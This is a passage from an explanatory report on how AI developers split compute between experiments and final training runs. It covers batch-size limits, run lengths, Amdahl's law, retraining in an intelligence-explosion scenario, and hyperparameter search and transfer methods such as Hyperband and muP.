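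OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In this account, applying the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the time or compute for, so it used a smaller model for the final run.

Companies' computing power has also grown faster than their spending. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later, roughly three times as much. Its computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, grew even more, by a factor of 4.5, from 386,000 to 1.74 million, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This includes running models for users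 (inference), which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Anthropic disclosed its spending in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense grew 3.8-fold, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of the $8.945 billion went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If more than half went to R&D, Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on it in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI did in all of 2024.

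Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. This estimate combines the quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with the 58% of revenue that went to compute, from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces the growth from $433 million in 2023 and estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x per year.

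These disclosures don't separate experiments from final runs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and included some of Anthropic's own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven R&D used about 12% of R&D compute in one week of July, and safety work used about 6%. Neither figure measures the share used for final runs. The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai therefore remain the best evidence of that share, although leading companies now spend several times as much as OpenAI did in 2024.

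### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has to test many ideas that turn out not to work. A company further behind could skip some of those tests by copying what did work, and so use a larger share of its compute for final runs. It can learn from published papers, rumours or researchers who change jobs, and sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some with several times less training compute.

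Developers that are behind can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose.

MiniMax's 22.6% fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments. Z.ai's 12.3% does not fit it well, because Z.ai was also well behind the frontier but its share is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai's true share may be even lower, since its R&D figure mainly covers payments to outside computing services and leaves out any hardware it owns. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is also close to the other two. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide error bars, cannot settle the question.

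The comparison also uses different years. OpenAI's 9.6% is for 2024, when it was paying for GPT-4.5, while the Chinese companies' figures mostly cover spending in 2025. If GPT-5 cost less than the $390 million calculated above for GPT-4.5, its final run was at most about 4% of OpenAI's projected R&D spending for 2025. OpenAI released other models that year, so the share for all final runs would be higher, but it may still have been lower than in 2024. A comparison within 2025 might support the idea more strongly than the published figures do.

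There are also reasons to expect only modest savings from copying. A follower still has to find out which details matter and make them work with its own data and software. It also has to develop its own reinforcement learning stage, because distillation doesn't fully replace it. MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more on other R&D compute than on final runs, which suggests that copying had not removed most of the need for that other compute. Leading companies can also read the followers' papers, so some of the savings go to both sides.

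### How many tests a budget buys

A larger budget buys more experiments only if it grows faster than the experiments do:

number of tests = experiment compute / compute per test

Suppose a company has 100 million GPU-hours for experiments and a useful test takes 10,000 GPU-hours, so it can run 10,000 tests. If its budget grows tenfold, to a billion GPU-hours, but the compute needed for a useful test also grows tenfold, to 100,000 GPU-hours, it can still run only 10,000 tests. If the compute per test grows only threefold, to 30,000 GPU-hours, it can run about 33,000.

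R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Applying those shares to OpenAI's computing power at the end of each year gives a rough estimate of its R&D compute, equivalent to about 284,000 H100s in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025. If useful tests had stayed the same size, OpenAI could have run roughly three times as many in 2025.

The compute needed for each test may have grown as fast as the compute used in final training runs, which Epoch AI found had been growing 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024. At that pace, OpenAI could have run only about two-thirds as many tests as the year before, despite having three times the compute. If the compute per test instead doubled every year, as Barnett found for the more compute-intensive innovations, OpenAI could have run about 1.5 times as many.

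OpenAI's actual final run probably shrank in 2025, so tests sized as a fixed fraction of it would have become cheaper. But GPT-5 relied more on post-training, where researchers had less experience and may have needed more tests. The calculation alone cannot show how many useful experiments OpenAI gained. That also requires evidence on how large a test has to be, which depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

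Budgets may not keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than the leading developers' models, so for now those developers can increase their compute faster than total supply grows by taking a larger share. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and data centres. If a company's R&D compute stopped growing while the compute needed for a useful test kept doubling every year, the company could run half as many tests after one year and an eighth as many after three.

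## How long experiments take, and what running them in parallel can do

A company with twice as many GPUs can run twice as many experiments, but it cannot always get each result in half the time. Each training step, in which the model reads one batch of text, starts from the parameters that the previous step adjusted. No GPU can begin step 500 before step 499 is finished, so

wall-clock time of a run = number of steps × time per step

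More GPUs shorten a training run mainly by making it possible to process more text in each step. If the batch and the number of GPUs both double, the run covers the same text in half as many steps, and each step takes about as long as before.

### The critical batch size

This works only up to a point. Each batch is a sample of text from which the computer estimates the best direction for the next adjustment. A larger sample gives a better estimate, but once the estimate is good, more text adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. For a batch of B tokens, the number of tokens D and the number of steps S that a model needs to reach a given loss are

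D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here D_min is the fewest tokens needed to reach the loss, S_min is the fewest steps, and B_crit, the critical batch size, is D_min / S_min. The second line follows from the first because S = D / B.

| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| A fifth of critical | 1.2 | 6 |
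| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

Raising the batch size from a fifth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps to a third and uses two-thirds more compute. Raising it further to ten times the critical size cuts the steps by less than half and multiplies the compute by 5.5.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text and does not depend on the size of the model. They also cite a fit by Zhang and colleagues, who define the critical size more strictly, as the point where a run needs 20% more text than the minimum:

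critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

This formula gives a batch of 2.3 million tokens and about 19,000 steps for Hugging Face's standard test on 45 billion tokens. It gives a batch of 31 million tokens and about 360,000 steps for SmolLM3's final run on 11.2 trillion tokens, although that extrapolates from a model with only 302 million parameters. The final run had 250 times as much text, but by this formula its batches could be only 13 times as large, so it would need 19 times as many steps, however many GPUs Hugging Face had.

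Researchers often stay well below the limit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the same formula, reduced the result by 20% for safety and rounded down to a power of two. For 45 billion tokens, that rule gives a batch of about a million tokens, which more than doubles the number of steps compared with training at the limit.

The limit also varies with the training method. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, retuning the learning rate for each. The best loss rose by at most 0.004, so the largest batch gave nearly the same result in an eighth of the steps. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens for that much text. Teams may therefore have to measure the limit for their own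 setup. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the cost of such experiments has held back research on the best batch size.

Better scheduling of batch sizes can also save steps. Merrill, Arora and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) that the critical batch size grows during training, so they started with small batches and enlarged them along the way. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model to a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. Another option is to train a smaller model on more text, because each step then takes less time and the extra text allows larger batches.

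### The time per step

Each step also takes longer than the arithmetic alone would, because the GPUs have to exchange results and wait for one another. *Dion3* (2026) says that training on 2,048 H100s typically runs at 40% of the rated speed for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Better software can recover some of the lost time. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained such models on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips. They rewrote the code for the models' experts and divided the optimizer's work differently among the chips, which made training up to 1.71 times as fast. At best, that would cut a ten-day run to under six days.

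Some designs avoid most of the communication. *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) divided an image generator into eight parts and trained each on its own GPU. Training took about 120 GPU-days in total, or 15 days with all eight GPUs working at once. More GPUs would have helped only if the researchers had also split the training of a single part across GPUs.

### How long the largest runs take

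Companies have mostly used extra GPUs to make their largest runs bigger, not shorter. Epoch AI has collected the lengths of many of them:

| Model | Published | Training FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Grok 3 took 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but slightly less time. The number of chips has kept growing since. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, which was its largest run when the model came out in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

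Across a wider set of leading language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months waste an opportunity. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips, for the same money, 1.35-fold, which makes 4.05-fold together. A run of T years then achieves an amount of training proportional to

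T / 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months. Faster progress shortens the best run length. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, gaining in about five weeks what now takes a year, the longest sensible run would be about 32 days by the same calculation.

### Waiting for generated text

Reinforcement learning adds its own delay, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. It writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. During training of the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768. At 50 tokens per second, an assumed but plausible speed, the longest would take about 11 minutes. With more GPUs, the model could write more answers at once, but it could not finish the longest one sooner.

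This delay is why the GPUs that updated Olmo 3 were idle about 75% of the time, even after Morrison and colleagues had done a lot to reduce it. The GPUs generating answers kept working while the others updated the model, and they switched to the updated parameters mid-answer. They also started a new answer as soon as one finished, instead of waiting for the longest in the batch, which avoided an estimated 54% waste. Faster updates would have helped little because generation was the slower step.

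The delay can be long even in a small project. *DRTriton* (2026) used eight H100s to train a language model to write efficient code for GPUs. Training on example answers took about two hours, and reinforcement learning took about ten days.

### Amdahl's law

These waiting times limit how much faster research becomes when AI speeds up only the human work. Suppose that this work takes up a share p of each research cycle and that AI makes it s times as fast. If the old cycle took 1 unit of time, the new one takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p / s for the rest, so

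speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − p).

Suppose a ten-day cycle has four days of thinking and coding and six days of waiting for the experiment. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, they take 0.4 days and the whole cycle takes 6.4, which makes it 1.56 times as fast. If they take no time, the cycle still takes six days, which makes it 1.67 times as fast. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent spent 90% of its ten weeks queueing or training, so speeding up the rest of its work could make it at most 1.11 times as fast.

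### Working while an experiment runs

The example assumes that the researcher does nothing during the six days of waiting, but few researchers work that way. One who starts on the next experiment as soon as the code for the last is ready can begin one every four days, or 2.5 in ten days, with an average of 1.5 running at a time. If AI cuts the work to 0.4 days per experiment, the researcher can begin 25 in ten days. That is a tenfold increase, compared with 1.56 times when the researcher waits for each experiment to finish, but it takes ten times as many GPUs because an average of 15 experiments now run at once.

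If the GPUs were already fully used, the researcher could not run more experiments of the same size, and could use the time saved only to choose and design experiments better. Amdahl's law therefore underestimates the number of experiments when GPUs are plentiful and overestimates it when they are scarce. It remains correct for a single line of work in which each experiment depends on the last, because each result still arrives 6.4 days after work on it began.

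Real projects run many experiments at once. Kyutai logged 3,534 runs for Moshi over nine months, or about 13 new runs a day. To fit into that time one after another, the runs would have had to average less than two hours each. The totals in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* imply that Kyutai kept more than 400 GPUs busy on average. Small runs can even share a GPU. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* reports ten runs whose durations add up to 105 hours but which all finished within 11 hours, apparently on a single GPU. Runs that share a GPU slow one another down, so running them in parallel probably saved less time than those figures suggest.

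Researchers can also choose shorter experiments. If a one-day test could replace the six-day one, the cycle with tenfold faster work would take 1.4 days, making it seven times as fast as the original. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects automated researchers to make this kind of change. With plentiful labour, they could watch every run and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Methods such as successive halving already stop runs early by a fixed rule. Automated researchers could also do more work that needs little training, such as improving prompts and the software around a finished model. The report cites OpenAI's success in predicting some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how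 a known recipe would scale, which is easier than finding out from a small test whether a new idea will work.

### Parallel and sequential search

Tests run in parallel cannot use one another's results, a drawback that the GPU count does not reflect. Suppose a team wants the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. It has narrowed the answer to one of 64 equal intervals, and each test takes a day. The team could test all 63 boundaries between the intervals at once and have the answer in one day. Or it could test the middle boundary, discard half the range, and repeat, which takes six days but only six runs.

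| Tests per round | Days | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 63 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

The team that works in a single round finishes six times as fast and uses 10.5 times as much compute. Most of its runs are wasted, because one result from the middle of the range would have made half of them unnecessary. Two rounds are a good compromise here, since they take one day longer than a single round but need less than a quarter of the runs.

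Parallel testing wastes nothing if the researcher needs every result anyway, as when repeating a run with five seeds. It works badly when the next idea comes from understanding the last result, because nobody can include that idea in the first round. Some steps also have to happen in order. A team cannot do the final mid-training run until pretraining has produced a model, though it can practise on an older one.

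Large groups of researchers face a similar problem, since people working at the same time duplicate work and miss one another's results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a mathematical model of AI research, assumes that the value of extra parallel workers grows with their number to the power 0.6. Under that assumption, 30 times as many researchers provide only 7.7 times as much labour, while the same number of researchers thinking 30 times as fast provide 30 times as much. The exponent has not been measured, but faster researchers do have a real advantage, because they can use each result before starting the next piece of work. These figures cover labour alone, not how it combines with compute.

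### Whether retraining slows self-improvement

The longest wait in AI development is usually the final training run. This wait leads to an objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the supply of chips stays fixed. The objection is that if each generation of AI has to train for three months before it can help design the next, progress cannot be faster than one generation every three months.

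Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that developers can shorten the runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. The paper estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its runs, which requires a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes 20% longer. In an extreme case where one efficiency doubling would have been enough, retraining makes it two, so it slows the fastest scenarios most.

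The note also simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research, with software at first doubling about once a month. In the simulation, capabilities eventually become infinite, which stands in for whatever limit they would meet in reality. The table gives the months this takes:

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
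|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, far more than a 20% increase. The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so that runs are already brief by the time AI does all the research. The simulation starts with runs of 30 or 100 days. Recent history is closer to the 100-day case. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the largest runs stayed at about three months while algorithms improved roughly threefold a year, so companies were using the gains to train better models. They would have more reason to shorten runs if progress became much faster, because a model would be out of date sooner, as in the 32-day calculation above.

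The reply also assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time, but the critical batch size can prevent that. Suppose a run already uses the largest useful batch, its steps cannot go any faster, and the efficiency gain comes from needing less text. Halving the text also lowers the critical batch size, so by Zhang and colleagues' formula the number of steps drops by only 31%. Halving the steps would require cutting the text by a factor of 3.7, or nearly two doublings of efficiency. The five doublings would then become about seven, a delay of nearly 40%. Forethought acknowledges in its note that retraining could slow progress much more if companies cannot spread training over enough chips.

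Another simplification in the 20% calculation makes the delay look too long. It treats research and retraining as consecutive steps, but a company can keep improving its software while the next model trains. In Forethought's later model, adding retraining only changed the chance of ten years of AI progress in a single year from 17% to 19%. That comparison leaves out part of the effect, because the starting speed in Forethought's model already allows for training time.

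Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better prompts, better tools or a short round of further training. Forethought considers this a way for progress to continue between long training runs. But further training is not always short now that it often includes reinforcement learning. That training took ten days for *DRTriton*, which is much less than three months but longer than the whole research cycle in the example above once AI has sped up the coding.

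## Methods that make experiments fewer or cheaper

Running experiments in parallel saves time but not compute. Many of the methods that save compute, by reducing the number of runs or the compute each run uses, began with the common task of finding good values for a model's settings, such as the learning rate.

### Random search

Grid search tries every combination of settings, so each added setting multiplies the number of runs. In the earlier example with 125 combinations, a fourth setting with five values would raise the number to 625. Random search draws a random value for every setting in each run, so the researcher can choose any number of runs.

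*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that random search works better than grid search when there are many settings, because usually only a few of them matter. Suppose a team has nine runs to tune two settings, and only the learning rate makes a difference. With a three-by-three grid, the team tries three learning rates, three times each, whereas with random search it tries nine.

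A researcher who knew which settings mattered could design a better grid, but those settings change from case to case. Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of small neural networks on eight sets of images. Between one and four settings mattered, depending on the images, and only the learning rate mattered every time. Their random searches of 8 runs did as well as or better than an earlier study's grid searches on the same images, which averaged 100 runs.

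The number of runs needed depends on how rare good combinations are. If a share p of all combinations is good enough, the chance that T random runs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^T

Random search needs 11 runs for a 95% chance of finding a good combination of settings if a quarter of the combinations are good, but 299 runs if only 1% are, so it does badly on models that are hard to tune. On deep belief networks, an older type of model with up to 32 settings, it matched or beat an expert's mix of manual and grid search on five of seven data sets but fell short on the other two. Grid search is still reasonable for one or two settings that clearly matter, such as the learning rate and batch size in the first *Predictable Scale* study.

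### Successive halving and Hyperband

Random search trains every candidate to the end, including the hopeless ones. Successive halving gives every candidate a short run, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left. A team can also keep a third or a quarter each time. With 64 candidates and a quarter kept, the costs are:

| Round | Candidates | Training for each | Total |
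|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 unit | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 units | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 units | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 units | 64 |

The total is 256 units. Training all 64 candidates for 64 units each would take 4,096, or 16 times as much. If the team continues the surviving runs instead of restarting them, the total falls to 208. This method saves no time for a team with enough GPUs to train every candidate at once, because the winner still has to train for 64 units.

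The method fails when early rankings differ from final ones. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a condition for a safe comparison. A run's loss tends to approach its final value during training, and a team can rank two candidates with certainty once each loss is within less than half the gap between their final losses. If one candidate will end at 2.50 and another at 2.54, both must be within 0.02 of their final values. Runs must therefore be longer when losses settle slowly or the candidates are similar, and the team does not know in advance how long.

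Early rankings are especially unreliable for the learning rate. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the training length at a fixed batch size. By that rule, the best learning rate for a complete run of 1/64 the full length is about eight times too high for the full run. A team that chose between candidates on such short runs could easily discard the best one. The researchers also tested 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate during training, and found that the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

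A team that uses successive halving has to choose between many candidates with very short first runs and fewer candidates with longer ones. Hyperband avoids the choice by doing successive halving several times with a different balance each time. Li and colleagues give an example in which no candidate trains for more than 81 passes through the data and a third of the candidates survive each round:

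| Candidates at the start | Passes in the first round | Rounds | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 | 405 |

The whole procedure tests 128 candidates in 1,701 passes, about a sixth of the number needed to train them all fully. The last row is ordinary random search, which works even if early results are useless, so Hyperband can be at most a constant factor slower than random search, as *DEHB* (2021) notes.

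Li and colleagues used Hyperband to tune eight settings of a small image-recognition network on three data sets, and it was more than 20 times as fast as random search. On two of the data sets, repeating only the procedure in the first row beat Hyperband, so the protection against misleading early results worsened Hyperband's performance there. On the third, a method that combined early stopping with a model of past results beat Hyperband.

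### Bayesian optimization

Unlike random search and Hyperband, Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose new candidates. After a few runs, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the loss for every untested combination of settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses these predictions to choose the next run, adds the result and refits the model.

A common rule is to choose the combination with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its result would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00. The model predicts a loss of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01 for a combination close to those already tested, and 3.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for one further away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 0.004 for the first and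 0.012 for the second. The program therefore tests the second, which has a worse predicted loss but a better chance of a large gain.

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) tested two methods of this kind on deep belief networks, for which random search had proved unreliable. The methods found significantly better settings than any reported before.

With Bayesian optimization, a team must either do its runs one after another or choose several at once with less information. The method's advantage tends to disappear as the number of settings grows, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that standard Bayesian optimization then does about as well as random search.

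Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 types of component in a language model. Training collapsed if certain learning rates were too high, and the limit differed between components by up to several orders of magnitude. The limits also depended on one another in ways that a smooth statistical model could not predict. As a result, many of the runs proposed by Bayesian optimization failed, and the researchers switched to trying small random changes to the best settings found so far.

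A small model with 50 million parameters needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss with one shared set of values as with the separate settings from this search. When the researchers used the separate settings in a run with about 420 times the compute, that factor fell to about 1.3.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

For the largest models, even ten full-length runs would cost too much. Researchers can instead tune a small model and use its settings for the large one, but with the usual setup the best learning rate changes with the model's width (the number of units in each layer). In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image network changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the small network's best rate gave very poor results in the large one.

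The reason is how each unit combines its inputs. It multiplies the signal from each of the n units in the layer below by a parameter called a weight, then adds up the results. At first the weights are random, so the n terms partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of n. Standard methods compensate by making the starting weights smaller in wider models.

Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes mostly push the sum in the same direction and their effect grows with n itself. With Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the width. This gives

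change in a unit's output ≈ learning rate × n × typical input

If a model becomes 16 times as wide, the same learning rate changes each unit's output 16 times as much, which can make training unstable. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, corrects this by dividing the learning rate of the inner layers by 16. The layer that reads in the tokens does not need the correction, because the number of signals entering it does not grow with width, and it would learn too slowly if the learning rate were lowered for the whole model. muP therefore has a separate rule for each type of layer, which keeps the best base learning rate about the same as the model gets wider.

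*Tensor Programs V* tests muP on a translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same compute, the researchers could try 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly and 35.33 when they tuned the narrow model and transferred the settings with muP. When they copied the settings without muP, training collapsed.

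They then used a 40-million-parameter model to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. It is unclear how much of that gain came from tuning, because the new model also used more precise arithmetic and a different form of attention.

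The Korean company Kakao recently used muP at a much larger scale, to choose the learning rate for a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Let's Scale Step by Step*). The researchers did five runs of a model a quarter as wide, each on about 500 billion tokens. At regular intervals, they averaged recent versions of the model and measured the loss, so each run gave results for many training lengths. They found the best learning rate for each length between 255 and 502 billion tokens and extended the trend to the 10 trillion tokens of the final run. This gave a rate of 0.000385, which muP let them use for the full-size model.

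The five runs took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Without muP, the team would also have had to test wider models, which it estimates would have taken another 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so muP cut the compute for the search to about a fifth. Kim and colleagues say the final run used 98 times the compute of the five small runs together. This seems to be a mistake, since the sizes they report imply about 100 times the compute of one small run and 20 times that of all five. Tuning the learning rate therefore took about 5% as much compute as the final run, not 1%.

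Nobody knows whether 0.000385 was the best learning rate, because checking would have required several full-size runs. Kim and colleagues point out that training was stable and that the model scored well on benchmarks, but a somewhat too low rate could have produced both results.

### Where the transfer breaks

muP's rules are for width, and Kim and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed for that reason. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that under muP the best learning rate still shifts as models get deeper. It proposes extra rules, called CompleteP, which kept the best rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. One of them divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers. Dividing by the square root of that number did not work in those experiments, but it did work in those of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) concludes that the question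 is not settled.

Settings also fail to transfer between short and long runs unless researchers rescale them, and the proposed rules conflict. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at different learning rates and fitted a formula to the best ones:

learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

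If the amount of text D doubles, this formula lowers the learning rate by 22%. The square-root rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues lowers it by 29%, while the formula from *Predictable Scale* raises it by 24%. The results differ partly because *Predictable Scale* also enlarges the batch, and larger batches need higher learning rates. But by the rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the larger batch would only shrink the cut from 29% to 14%, not turn it into an increase. A team that uses one of these formulas in a different setup therefore still has to test it.

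Zhou and colleagues also compared their formula with muP on models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The models that used the formula scored clearly higher on general-knowledge tests in English and Chinese. The 4-billion-parameter model differed from the small model used for muP only in width, so muP's difficulty with depth cannot explain the gap at that size. However, fitting the formula took runs at four model sizes, whereas muP needs runs at only one.

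Even where muP works, it may not be for the reason first proposed. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how weight changes affected language models' outputs during training. The changes lined up only briefly, at the start, with the inputs in the way muP assumes. After that, the same percentage change in the weights had about the same effect in wide and narrow models, so muP's lower learning rate for wide models would have made them learn too slowly.

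In the setups where muP worked well, weight decay made up for this. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and after a while its shrinking effect balances the growth from training. From then on,

percentage change in the weights per step ∝ √(learning rate × weight decay)

When a model becomes 16 times as wide, muP divides the learning rate by 16. One common variant of weight decay effectively multiplies the decay setting by 16, so the product of the learning rate and the decay setting stays the same and muP's correction disappears. In experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred well only with this variant. They conclude that muP mainly gives wide models a gentler start to training, and they were able to largely replace it by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning.

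Teams cannot yet use theory to decide when to trust hyperparameter transfer. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), existing proofs that it works cover only restricted cases, such as networks without the nonlinear steps that real models need.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers also have to choose between data sets, which have no single number to rescale. The simplest method is to train one small model on each data set and pick the winner. Another is to train models of several sizes on each, known as a scaling ladder, and fit a scaling law such as

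loss = A / C^α + E

Here C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how quickly the loss approaches E. With three unknowns, the fit needs at least three sizes. In this invented example, the last column comes from the fitted curve:

| Data set | 1 unit of compute | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.64 | 2.51 |
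| Y | 3.05 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.44 |

The ladder shows that Y improves faster with size and will probably do better than X at full size. A team that tested only the smallest size would pick X. The ladder takes 111 units for each data set, about a ninth of a full-size run.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often such predictions are right. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data sets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which took about 820,000 GPU-hours. They ranked the data sets by the largest models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Then, for every pair of data sets, they checked whether results from smaller models predicted which one ranked higher.

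Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better data set in about 80% of the 300 pairs, versus 50% by chance. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a run at this size took about 2% of the compute of a full-size one. Testing all 25 data sets this way would take a little more than half the compute of one full-size run.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of the ladder method. None led to better decisions than testing at a single small size with the same compute. This is surprising, because the curves for different data sets often crossed, as in the example above. But a ladder divides its compute between several runs, and chance variation in each run affects the fitted curve. A team could instead use all of that compute for one test closer to the final size.

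How well small models predict also depends on what researchers measure. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute gave useful predictions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the trial run was nearly as large as the full run. On two programming tests, small models almost never solved a problem, so their scores gave no information about the data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the models assigned to correct solutions, about 80% of predictions were right. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

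The 80% figure comes from extrapolating to a target model with only seven times as many parameters as the small one. Companies often extrapolate much further and may do worse. The figure also counts all mistakes equally, though choosing the worse of two almost identical data sets does little harm.

### Sharing weights between designs

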